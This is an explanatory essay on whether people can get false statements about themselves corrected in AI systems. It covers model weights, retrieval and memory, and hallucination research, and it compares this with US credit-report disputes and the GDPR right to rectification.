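# Can People Correct What an AI System Believes About Them?

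## Where an AI system holds information about a person, and what counts as correcting it

Correcting information about a person means replacing a false statement about her with the true one. In a credit file or a hospital record, someone finds the entry, looks at the evidence and changes it. Systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which are built on large language models, now answer questions about private individuals as well as famous ones, and some of their answers are false. These systems don't keep a file on each person. A false statement can come from any of three places, each of which is corrected differently, and one of them has no entry to change.

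We use *belief* as shorthand for what a system reliably states about a person or reliably acts on. The word doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Reliability matters because a system can make a false statement once and never repeat it.

In an invented case, Marta Quill is a dentist in Galway with a clean record. Another dentist of the same name, in Leeds, lost her licence in 2019. A patient asks an AI assistant about the Galway dentist, and the assistant replies that she has lost her licence.

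### The weights, the retrieval store and memory

A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. The calculation depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. The developer's software adjusts these numbers repeatedly so that the model assigns higher probability to the text of a huge corpus, most of it from the web. If the corpus contains a page about Quill, that page slightly changes many of the weights, and its effects are mixed with those of every other page. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the result as statistical associations between a subject, a property and a value, in this case Marta Quill, licence status and "revoked".

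*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly find and delete an association of this kind in a model, as they could in a database, because the model's weights are not directly interpretable. The training corpus is not a reliable guide to what a model holds either, since a model may retain nothing of a page in its corpus and may output statements that no page contains. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) therefore insists that anyone who wants to know what a model holds must examine the model itself. Lawyers disagree about whether a model can be said to hold personal data at all. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argues that training converts personal data into abstract mathematical representations and loses the reference to specific individuals, a view summarised in *Reputation Management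 in the ChatGPT Era* (2024).

A model may hold little information about obscure people. According to Staufer, models often group rarely mentioned individuals into clusters, which limits their ability to reconstruct details specific to one person. If a dentist appears only in a single directory listing, the model's weights may encode just a surname and what is typical of dentists.

Many systems search before they answer. The software uses the user's question to search a *retrieval store*, which may be an index of the web or a company's own documents, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. An error about Quill can enter here even if the weights contain nothing about her. For example, a directory may have merged the two dentists, and the model repeats the mistake. The faulty text is then on an identifiable site that somebody runs. The model can also introduce an error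 when the stored text is correct. It may process an accurate newspaper report on the Leeds case to answer a question about Galway and attribute the revocation to the wrong woman. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme (2026) ask researchers to distinguish errors in the source material from errors that a model introduces while processing correct material. They consider the second kind more relevant because most applications involve some processing.

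An assistant's *memory* consists of notes, summaries or profiles that it saves from past sessions and loads in later ones. Suppose a clinic manager who is recruiting asks about Quill and receives the false answer. The assistant saves a note that Quill has no licence. A month later it loads the note and leaves her off a shortlist, although the directory has since corrected its page. The note is only text, so changing it is technically easy, but it is stored in the manager's account, where Quill cannot see it. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that memory controls affect only what the application has stored from conversations, not what the model learned in training.

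Errors spread between the three places. An assistant can save a retrieved falsehood to memory. Someone can publish a falsehood that an assistant generated, and the page may then enter search indexes and the training data of later models. The patient who reads that Quill has lost her licence sees only that sentence and cannot tell how the error got there.

### Copied, made up or wrongly inferred

Where an error is stored is a separate question from how it arose. Some errors come from a source the system repeats, such as a web page that was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. In these cases the source can at least be corrected, which helps any system that runs a new search.

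A *hallucination*, by contrast, is a false statement that a model generates without having copied it from any source. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), stresses that the system has produced new content and that its training text need not have been faulty. In Jansen's example, ChatGPT stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The murders were fictional, but the output gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. Such inventions tend to be mixed with true details, which make them more credible and easier to connect to a real person.

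A system may also hold *inferred data*, which it has guessed from other information. An inference can be false even when everything it rests on is true. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of a model that describes a woman as a mother because she is a woman. In tests with 303 ordinary residents of the European Union, Staufer and Morehouse found that OpenAI's GPT-4o model could produce 11 of 50 personal attributes with at least 60 percent accuracy, among them hair colour, languages spoken and sexual orientation. That is impressive for people with little presence online, but for some of these attributes the model may be wrong about as many as two people in five. Staufer and Morehouse caution that a correct answer may reflect something the model learned about the person, a plausible inference or an arbitrary output, and that probing from outside does not easily separate these.

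Deleting a person's data does not prevent a model from making inferences about her. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes all of one person's data and retrains the model. A user then types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with patterns it learned from similar people to produce a statement about her health.

Confusion between namesakes does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Magnussen and Böhme cite a model that merged two American senators called Grundy, who served a century apart, into one man with two terms of office. Every date was correct for one of the two men. The confusion is perhaps best classed as a wrong inference about who is who, but Quill's trouble could have any of the three origins. The directory may have merged the two dentists before the model did, or the model may have produced a revocation without drawing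 on anything from Leeds. Magnussen and Böhme also compared three influential accounts of hallucination and found no consensus on what the word covers, and none of the three accounts mentions people who share a name.

### Why models guess facts about people

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, each gave a different wrong title. All three also gave the wrong year, and two named the wrong university.

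Their explanation is statistical and starts from a sorting task in which half the statements are true ones from the training corpus and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can do the sorting if every statement it gives more than a certain probability counts as "true". Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates falsehoods at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it missorts, provided the model is roughly *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus on the whole. Ordinary training pushes models towards calibration, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false birthdays, even if its corpus contains no errors.

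It is hard for a model to tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones because they follow no pattern and can't be inferred from other facts about a person. Each right answer has 364 wrong alternatives. Einstein's birthday appears in the training data so often that models rarely get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all.

It follows that, after the initial stage of training, a model's rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the corpus. If 20 percent of birthday facts occur only once, we should expect false answers on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts some small terms, which come to about two percentage points for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples, leaving a floor of 18 percent. The share of facts that occur once is a measure, going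 back to Alan Turing, of how much a sample has missed. When many birthdays appear only once, many others will not appear at all, so the facts the model gets wrong are not necessarily the ones that occur once.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts and models fresh from the initial stage of training, before developers refine them. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one form of an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, and that removing this dependence on size requires a further assumption. The theorem also does not apply to a model that answers "I don't know", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

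Kalai and colleagues argue that refined models still guess because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model optimised for such tests does better by guessing. Search reduces hallucination, but this scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in training, or training models to refuse questions about people who are not famous.

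A dentist's licence status is less arbitrary than a birthday, because nearly all practising dentists have a licence and a model that always answered "licensed" would rarely be wrong. But once a model has started a sentence about a revocation, the year, the reason and the name of the tribunal are as arbitrary as a birthday, and those details make the story convincing.

A hallucination may have no stored entry to correct. If a model gives three different years when asked three times about Quill's revocation, none of those years is stored anywhere. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a technical paper on detecting such answers, treats mutually incompatible replies to the same question as a sign that no stable belief underlies them. The model lacks the fact and tends to make one up, so correcting it means adding the fact or getting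 the model to abstain. Some hallucinations repeat the same false story on every attempt. These count as beliefs in the sense used here, but they have no source to amend, so correcting them still means changing the model's behaviour.

### Correction and its substitutes

In Quill's case, a corrected system would state that Marta Quill of Galway holds a licence and that the dentist who lost hers is a different person, in Leeds. European law calls this kind of correction *rectification* and links it to a general duty to keep personal data accurate. Three other remedies often replace it.

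*Erasure* removes information without replacing it, which suits someone who wants a system to hold nothing about her. It suits Quill less well, because patients will keep asking about her, and a model with no information about her licence may guess again. Erasing information from the training corpus also doesn't guarantee that it won't appear in outputs. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can generate a particular phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers, even after its developer has removed every trace of that number from the corpus.

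*Suppression* stops a system from showing information that it still holds, usually by filtering its output. In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Magnussen and Böhme report that the remedy was a filter that blocked his name entirely. This removed the accusation, but it also meant that readers and prospective employers could no longer find his work through Copilot. A filter on the words "Marta Quill" would do further harm, since it would also hide the true and useful information that the Leeds dentist is not allowed to practise.

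A *note of dispute* leaves the false statement in place and records that the person contests it. It costs the company little, and the company does not have to decide who is right. A patient would read that Quill has lost her licence and that she denies it, which is arguably worse for Quill than no mention of her licence at all.

### Six tests

Whether a procedure really corrects an error depends on six things.

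1. The person can find out what the system holds about her.
2. Someone decides on evidence what is true.
3. The true statement replaces the false one in every wording, and in what follows from it.
4. Nothing else suffers damage.
5. The fix lasts and reaches copies.
6. The person can check it.

Asking a chatbot one question may not reveal what the model associates with a person, because small changes in wording can alter the answer. Quill might ask whether she is in good standing, get a reply that mentions no problems, and miss the revocation that appears when a patient asks about complaints. Staufer and Morehouse built a tool that tests a model more systematically. For each of 50 attributes, it uses up to five differently worded sentences and compares the probability the model assigns to one value with the probabilities of rival values. It then repeats the comparison with "this person" in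 place of the name, to see how much the name itself contributes. In their studies, 72 percent of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. The tool covers only the model, so Quill would also need to know which pages the search brings up, and she has no access to notes in a clinic manager's account.

Deciding what is true is easy in her case because a dental register lists both women, though somebody still has to consult it. Magnussen and Böhme warn against assuming that a model will recognise inaccurate data when it has never seen the correct information. A company can't just take the applicant's word either, since the Leeds dentist has good reason to send the same request. No register can settle whether an inference such as "Dr Quill is careless" is true.

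The third test is the most demanding. After a real correction, the system answers correctly when a patient asks whether Quill is licensed, and also when someone asks, without naming her, which Galway dentists have lost their licences. It must do the same in Polish. It must also conclude that she may treat patients, that a clinic may hire her, and that there was no tribunal. An engineer who edits the weights to install the sentence "Marta Quill is licensed" has met the test only if the edit also corrects these other answers and conclusions.

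Correcting a claim about one person can damage accurate information about another, which is a particular risk when they share a name. A clumsy fix also clears the Leeds dentist, whom a regulator has barred, and a patient there then trusts that dentist. Corrections can also cause less obvious harm. Bogen and colleagues observe that removing a chosen set of facts may change a model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions, sometimes unpredictably.

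A correction may not last, because a company may correct its present model and then train the next one on a corpus that still contains the faulty directory. Errors are harder to correct in copies. Other firms build *derived models* by training a released model further, compressing it or merging it with others, and these may inherit the error. Grasshoff and colleagues call them "models in the dark", because a person who complains about one product rarely knows which others come from the same model. They consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model. Meta's Llama models alone had passed a billion downloads by March 2025.

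Checking a correction involves the same difficulties as finding the error, plus one more. If Quill asks again and the revocation does not appear, she cannot tell from that single reply whether the company corrected the error, merely filtered it out, or changed nothing and the model happened to omit it this time. Grasshoff and colleagues report that no standard mechanism exists for verifying that a model has unlearned something. At a minimum, Quill would need to ask many questions in varied wordings, on more than one occasion, and the company would need to tell her what it changed and where.

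## Disputing an error in a US credit report

A credit file is one of the easiest places to correct a false statement about someone. Each debt has its own entry, which a clerk can change in moments, so the difficulties of editing model weights don't arise. Americans have also had a legal right to dispute errors since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. If people still cannot get errors corrected, there must be reasons other than technical difficulty, and those reasons may also apply to AI companies.

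Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate US credit reporting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises them, reports that more than 200 million Americans have credit files and that nearly 15,000 *furnishers*, mostly lenders and debt collectors, supply the information in those files (*Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, 2022). The bureaus sell the compiled reports to lenders, landlords and employers.

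### Mixed files

In another invented case, Walter Pruitt of Tulsa applies for a mortgage and finds that his Equifax report lists a credit card he never had, with $4,200 unpaid. The card belongs to another Walter Pruitt, of the same age, in Oklahoma City. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, lists such *mixed files*, which contain other people's information, among the common errors in credit reports. It also lists debts run up by identity thieves and living people marked as dead.

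Mixed files come from the way bureaus sort incoming records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act, describes the process in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). A record arrives with a name, an address, a birth date and perhaps a Social Security number, and the bureau must decide whose file it belongs in. The number is unique to one person, but lenders often omit it, and people misremember or mistype it. The bureaus therefore accept a record whose number does not match if the other details match strongly enough. This rule puts many records with typing errors in the right file, but it occasionally puts one Pruitt's debts in the other's file. A stricter rule would leave some people's accounts out of their own files.

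This is the same confusion as with the two dentists in Galway and Leeds, except that Pruitt can see it. His report shows the lender and the account, so he knows which entry to challenge.

### One dispute from start to finish

Pruitt writes to Equifax. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, which contains section 611 of the Act, requires the bureau to reinvestigate for free within 30 days. The bureau gets up to 15 more days if he sends further relevant information during that time. It may drop the dispute as frivolous, for example because he sent too little information to investigate, but then it must tell him why within five business days and say what it needs. Otherwise, it must notify the furnisher, here the bank that issued the card, within five business days of receiving the dispute and pass on all the relevant information he has sent.

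The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, gives the best account of what happens to disputes in practice. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings, which describe its procedures up to January 2025. The order required Equifax to change some of those procedures.

The dispute first loses information when Equifax receives it. If Pruitt uses the website, he must pick a description from a menu that covers less than a quarter of Equifax's internal dispute codes. If he writes or phones, an agent picks the code, and Equifax's procedures encouraged agents to use a few generic ones. Equifax then sends the bank a form through e-OSCAR, an exchange it owns with three other credit reporting agencies. The form contains one or two numeric codes, any documents Pruitt supplied and sometimes a line of text, which the CFPB found could be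 "cryptic or garbled".

The bank replies with a two-digit code to tell Equifax to keep, change or delete the entry, and has no way to explain what it checked. In a mixed file, this exchange can go wrong even if the bank is careful. The bank looks up the account, finds that a Walter Pruitt does owe $4,200 on it, and correctly confirms the debt. The bureau made the mistake when it attached the record to the wrong man, but it asked the bank to look for the error.

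Section 611 requires the bureau to review everything relevant that the consumer submits, not just forward a code. The CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review, even when the consumer's documents contradicted it. Equifax recognised only a narrow set of documents as proof. These generally had to show the consumer's name, address and full account number, so it rejected genuine letters that showed only part of the account number. It did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected a document. Its agents never looked at most of the documents people uploaded through its website.

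The bureau must change or delete an entry that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. Pruitt therefore doesn't have to prove that the card belongs to someone else, and if the bank never replies, the bureau should delete the entry. In practice, though, a reply of "accurate" from the bank counts as verification, however little the bank did to check.

Deletion suits Pruitt because the card doesn't belong in his file, but it is a poor remedy for someone whose entry is partly right. The FTC gives the example of a consumer who asks a bureau to correct the balance on an account. If the bureau can't confirm with the furnisher that the account exists, it removes the whole account. Losing a good account can hurt the consumer. ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, interviewed Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas whose mortgage history had disappeared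 from his reports. He had paid that mortgage for a decade, and lenders now told him he did not have enough years of credit to refinance.

Equifax must send Pruitt the result in writing within five business days of finishing its investigation, with a copy of his revised report. If he asks, it must also describe how it reached its decision. The CFPB found that in some letters Equifax said both that it had verified the information as accurate and that it had deleted it. The letters didn't show the entry before and after, so people had trouble telling what had changed. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax wrote to tell about 250,000 people that their cases were still open when it had already closed them.

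If the card stays on his report, Pruitt may add a statement of his side. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps him write it. Later reports that list the card must include the statement or a summary of it.

If Equifax removes the card from Pruitt's report, whoever bought the old report still has a copy. He can have Equifax notify anyone who received it in the past six months, or employers who received it in the past two years, but only if he names them. He also has to deal with the two other bureaus. The Act requires the national bureaus to run a system through which a furnisher that finds an error can report it to all of them. Even so, the CFPB reported in its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) that it often encountered people who had disputed the same error with all three bureaus and received different outcomes.

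### How deleted entries come back

Suppose Equifax deletes the card, and the bank later sells the debt to a collection company that reports it under its own name. The debt is then back on the wrong Pruitt's file. The Act's term for this is *reinsertion*. A bureau may not put a deleted item back unless the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate. If the bureau does put it back, it must notify the consumer within five business days and tell him which furnisher was involved. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing.

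Equifax usually hid a deleted item from reports but kept a trace of it in its system, so that the software could recognise the item and block it if it arrived again. In some cases it erased the item completely, which left nothing to compare new records with. Complete erasure therefore makes a correction less durable in any system that keeps taking in new data from the same sources.

The record Equifax kept of a removed item often failed to stop the item from returning. Equifax's software blocked a new record only if certain fields matched the old one exactly or nearly so, and a debt reported by a new collector could get through. Some furnishers could also send batch files that overwrote information Equifax had already corrected. Equifax had no dispute code for complaints that an item had returned and treated them as new disputes. It also presumed that a third or later dispute about the same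 item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information.

The frequency of reinsertion is hard to estimate. The CFPB wrote of "numerous occasions" but gave no rate. In a 2015 follow-up to its 2012 study, the FTC looked for people whose negative information had reappeared after removal and found two, about 1 percent of those whose reports had changed. This suggests that the risk to any one person is low, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and a deleted debt could reappear years later if a collector buys it.

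### How many disputes succeed

The FTC's 2012 study remains valuable because it followed ordinary people through the whole dispute process. Its contractors invited consumers at random from the bureaus' files, aiming for a sample with credit scores similar to the population's. The 1,001 people who took part each reviewed their reports, 2,968 in total, with a study associate who helped them spot possible errors. The study counted only errors in information used to calculate credit scores. When people disputed such an error, FICO, the company behind the most widely used score, calculated what their score would be if they were right. The associates then obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed.

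Of the 1,001 participants, 262 filed a dispute with at least one bureau, and 206 of them got at least one item changed. For 97 people, 37 percent of those who filed, the bureaus changed every disputed item, leaving nothing on their reports that they had called false. The bureaus changed only some of the disputed items for another 109 people and none for the remaining 56.

Nearly four in five people who disputed an entry got some change to their reports, but more than three in five still had at least one entry they considered wrong. Credit scores changed for 129 people, and 52 of them moved into a better risk category for car loans, which could mean a lower interest rate. Across individual reports, 211 scores changed after the disputes, and 363 would have changed if the bureaus had accepted every claim.

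People who dispute on their own probably do worse than this, since the participants had expert help in finding errors. Only 3.9 percent of those invited took part, but the FTC found that they resembled non-respondents on most factors that affect credit scores, and it expected any bias to be modest. A more serious problem is that the study had no independent record of which entries were correct. It counted an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the entry, so a disputed entry that the bureau left unchanged may have been a real error that it missed or a debt the consumer did owe.

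For its 2015 follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 people whose disputes had ended with something unresolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least part of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Nearly a third of the people surveyed had, by their own later account, asked a bureau to remove something true, which is a reason not to grant every request. Some of the 42 who planned to give up may have been wrong too, but nobody had convinced them of it.

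### Complaints to the regulator

The FTC called its 2015 study the final one, and the bureaus don't publish the outcomes of the disputes they handle themselves. More recent evidence comes from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards each one to the bureau. The bureau has 60 days to answer and then picks a category for the outcome. "Relief" usually means that the bureau reports having changed the person's file. The complaints over-represent disputes in which the ordinary procedure had failed, because about nine in ten people whose complaints concern accuracy or a failed investigation say they had already disputed the problem with the bureau.

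The three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25 percent of the complaints that the Act requires them to review in 2019, but in less than 2 percent in 2021, a drop that no change in the law or in the files explains. The CFPB's 2022 report found that in 2020 the bureaus had changed how they responded, and that they no longer answered complaints they suspected a third party had helped write. Two of the three had also cut the staff who handled complaints and disputes.

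The CFPB published these findings in January 2022 and later that year issued guidance on how to investigate disputes properly. By the time of its 2023 report, TransUnion was reporting relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax officially reported none, but its letters to consumers suggested to the CFPB that it was granting relief at a similar rate. The bureaus had the same kind of records as the year before, but now a regulator with the power to sue them had publicly objected.

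In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, took over the CFPB and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The agency froze investigations and dropped several enforcement actions, including a lawsuit accusing TransUnion of deceptive practices. ProPublica analysed the complaint data up to February 2026 and found that Experian had resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate started to fall in the summer of 2025 and had dropped by about half by October. Equifax showed no similar decline. It had signed its consent order days before the change of president and was bound by it for years.

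The comparison suggests that enforcement raises correction rates, but it covers only three companies and is not an experiment. The order did not specifically mention how Equifax answers complaints sent through the CFPB, and it gave the company about a year to make many of the changes. If the order kept Equifax's rate up in 2025, that was probably because Equifax's managers knew that someone might check. ProPublica also found that the CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it.

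In June 2026 the CFPB, under its new leadership, said that the bureaus' relief rates were not strictly comparable because the bureaus had defined relief differently. It added that the three together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. If Experian granted relief in under 1 percent of cases, it contributed very little to that rise, and nearly all of it must have come from the other two bureaus as complaints multiplied. Different definitions can explain why one bureau's rate is higher than another's, but they can explain the sharp fall in Experian's rate only if Experian changed its own definition. It may have done something similar. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows Experian closing more complaints with "administrative responses", which companies use when they consider that a complaint does not need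 a substantive answer. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the fall.

In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. This will make it harder for outsiders to follow what happens next.

### Credit-repair firms and mass filing

The bureaus blame the low rates on the complaints themselves, telling ProPublica that many are illegitimate and that a large share come from credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports. Experian accused some of these firms of misleading customers into believing the firms can remove accurate information. TransUnion attributed the decline in its rate to a new process that sends inadequately documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel.

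The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Complaints about credit reporting alone grew from more than 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025. The CFPB attributes this growth to credit-repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can file on a person's behalf. The Act also gives people a reason to file in bulk, because disputes are free and the credit bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify. Someone who challenges 20 true debts may get one removed from their report because a furnisher failed to reply.

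Regulators accepted that abuse exists but rejected how the bureaus handled it. The law lets a third party complain on a consumer's behalf if it has permission and discloses its role. In its 2022 report, the CFPB found that the bureaus used "speculative criteria" to identify suspected third parties and left many consumers without an answer. A year later, it concluded that these policies had failed to achieve their stated purpose and had harmed consumers. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee both found the bureaus' filters too broad.

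Mass filing also doesn't explain the differences between companies. Equifax faced the same surge in 2025, and the relief it gave mostly kept pace. Mass filing doesn't explain why relief rose sharply in 2022 either, at bureaus that had long complained of unfounded claims.

The CFPB has since moved closer to the bureaus' view. On 4 February 2026 it added notices to its complaint form telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they have first disputed the error with the bureau. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, observed that the change appeared to follow industry requests made the month before. The rule depends on records of earlier disputes, which consumers and bureaus disagree about. From 2024 to mid-2025, about 90 percent of the people complaining reported an earlier dispute, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37 percent of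 cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent. Experian's figure matched or exceeded the consumers'. Some people may have falsely reported a dispute, but it would be odd if they did so only in complaints about Equifax and TransUnion.

### Technology or incentives

Some of these failures were technical. In March 2022 Equifax made a faulty change to the software that calculates credit scores. The error lasted three weeks and lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points. Equifax has since agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over it, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Another coding error that month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Matching records to people is also technically hard, and some mixed files will occur under any rule.

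Most of the failures in the consent order are different. When people disputed a bankruptcy, Equifax's policies did not have its agents check PACER, the federal courts' own database, which is cheap and readily available. The agents relied on a vendor's automated search, even when the consumer had sent documents that contradicted it. A competent software team could easily make the changes the CFPB required. Equifax must check furnishers' replies for contradictions, keep track of furnishers that seem not to investigate, show consumers each entry before and after the dispute, and recognise a debt that returns under a new collector's name. Equifax said it had settled to put the investigation behind it and had invested more than $1.5 billion in technology and infrastructure, according to NBC New York's *CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*.

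The credit bureaus employ few people to investigate disputes. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million line items, or about 222,000 items per worker. If they had handled every item themselves, working 250 eight-hour days, each worker would have had 32 seconds per item. Spending 15 minutes on each item would have required about 4,750 workers. TransUnion's software handled much of this work without anyone reading the disputes. The company told ProPublica that it has since added staff but would not say how many.

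A few minutes spent reading Rebecca Sheppard's documents might have resolved her dispute. Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit reports. Her score fell by about 85 points, which hindered her plan to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then, in June 2025, complained through the CFPB. All three bureaus, including Equifax, whose overall rate had held steady, answered that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents. In December she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

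Sheppard could see the false entry, she had evidence from the people who managed the loan, and one deletion would have removed it. There was no obvious technical obstacle. The bureaus' customers are the lenders who buy reports, and people like Sheppard can neither opt out nor go elsewhere. Lenders do want accurate files, and the FTC notes that this gives bureaus a reason to be accurate. But a lender that turns away a good borrower because of a false debt seldom learns of its mistake, so lenders put little pressure on bureaus to fix this kind of error. In 2022 Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, described the bureaus as an oligopoly with "little incentive to treat consumers fairly" over errors.

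Penalties have done little to change the financial incentives. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for practices going back to October 2017. If Equifax handled disputes at its present rate throughout, the fine comes to about 23 cents per dispute, far less than the cost of having someone read a letter. Complying with the order probably costs Equifax more than the fine. The CFPB also sued Experian in January 2025 over what it called "sham investigations" (National Mortgage Professional, *Equifax Paying $15 Million For Consumer Dispute Failures*, 2025). Experian denies the allegations.

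As the CFPB has pulled back, enforcement has come to depend more on private lawsuits. Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. But some courts excuse a bureau if it can characterise a dispute as "legal", or the error as not "objective and verifiable", and the NCLC criticises these decisions. A bureau could try the "legal" argument against someone like Sheppard, since who owes a debt is in some sense a legal question.

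Congress amended the law in 2018 to treat veterans' medical debts differently. A veteran can now send a bureau proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for a medical debt, and the bureau must then delete the debt and notify the furnisher. It doesn't first ask the furnisher whether the veteran is right. If a similar rule had covered other debts, the letter from the loan's account manager could have settled Sheppard's case.

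## The right to rectification in Europe, and whether it reaches model weights

Walter Pruitt's right to dispute a debt comes from a law Congress wrote about one industry. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a general right to have their *personal data* corrected, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It applies to almost any organisation that handles such data. The duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Marta Quill, the dentist in Galway, can therefore write to the directory that confused her with her namesake and to the company that runs the AI assistant, and both must answer. Regulators disagree about whether the company must also correct the model's weights, because they disagree about whether the weights contain personal data.

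### Accuracy, correction, restriction and notice

Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) note in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that the word "reasonable" arguably lets a controller take cost into account. This could excuse a company that would have to retrain a model to correct an error.

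Article 16 gives Quill a matching right to have inaccurate data rectified "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. The statement resembles the one Pruitt may attach to his credit report, but it is for filling gaps, and a controller can't offer it instead of correcting false data. Häuselmann and Custers add that nobody has settled what a controller must do with such a statement. The controller normally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex.

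Article 18 lets a person restrict the use of a disputed fact while the controller checks it. During that time the controller may store the data, but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent, to pursue legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or to serve an important public interest. Pruitt has no such protection, since Equifax may keep selling reports that list the card while it investigates. A directory can comply by hiding Quill's listing for a few weeks. An AI company cannot set aside one statement in a model's weights, so the closest it could come is filtering the assistant's answers about her.

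After a correction, Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The controller must also name these recipients if the person asks, whereas Pruitt has to name the buyers of his old report himself. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that AI developers who share training datasets use automated interfaces or download logs to reach recipients, and licences that oblige later users to apply corrections. These measures help little on the open web, because a directory rarely knows which AI companies have copied its pages and so usually cannot notify them.

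### Accurate for what purpose

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings bind national courts, considers whether data are accurate for the purpose they serve. Some guidance instead treats accuracy as a matter of fact. For example, PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, holds that different people who check the same data must reach the same verdict.

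The Court took this approach in *Nowak* (2017), a case under the GDPR's predecessor. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed a professional exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the right to rectification did not let a candidate correct wrong answers. The purpose of the script was to record what he knew on the day, and his mistakes were part of an accurate record. The script would be inaccurate if, for instance, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers and credited him with someone else's answers, which is the same error as in Pruitt's mixed credit file.

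Häuselmann and Custers conclude that the accuracy the law requires depends on what is at stake for the person. They would set a high standard for data that affect loans, jobs or university places, and a much lower one for Netflix's guesses about which films someone will like. The GDPR doesn't specify levels of accuracy, and regulators have offered little guidance.

An AI company might use this to argue that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text, so a false sentence about Quill is no more inaccurate than a wrong answer in Nowak's script. The argument is weak if the company offers its assistant as a way to find things out. A patient who asks about a dentist's licence wants to know whether she has one, and Quill could lose her patients if the answer is wrong.

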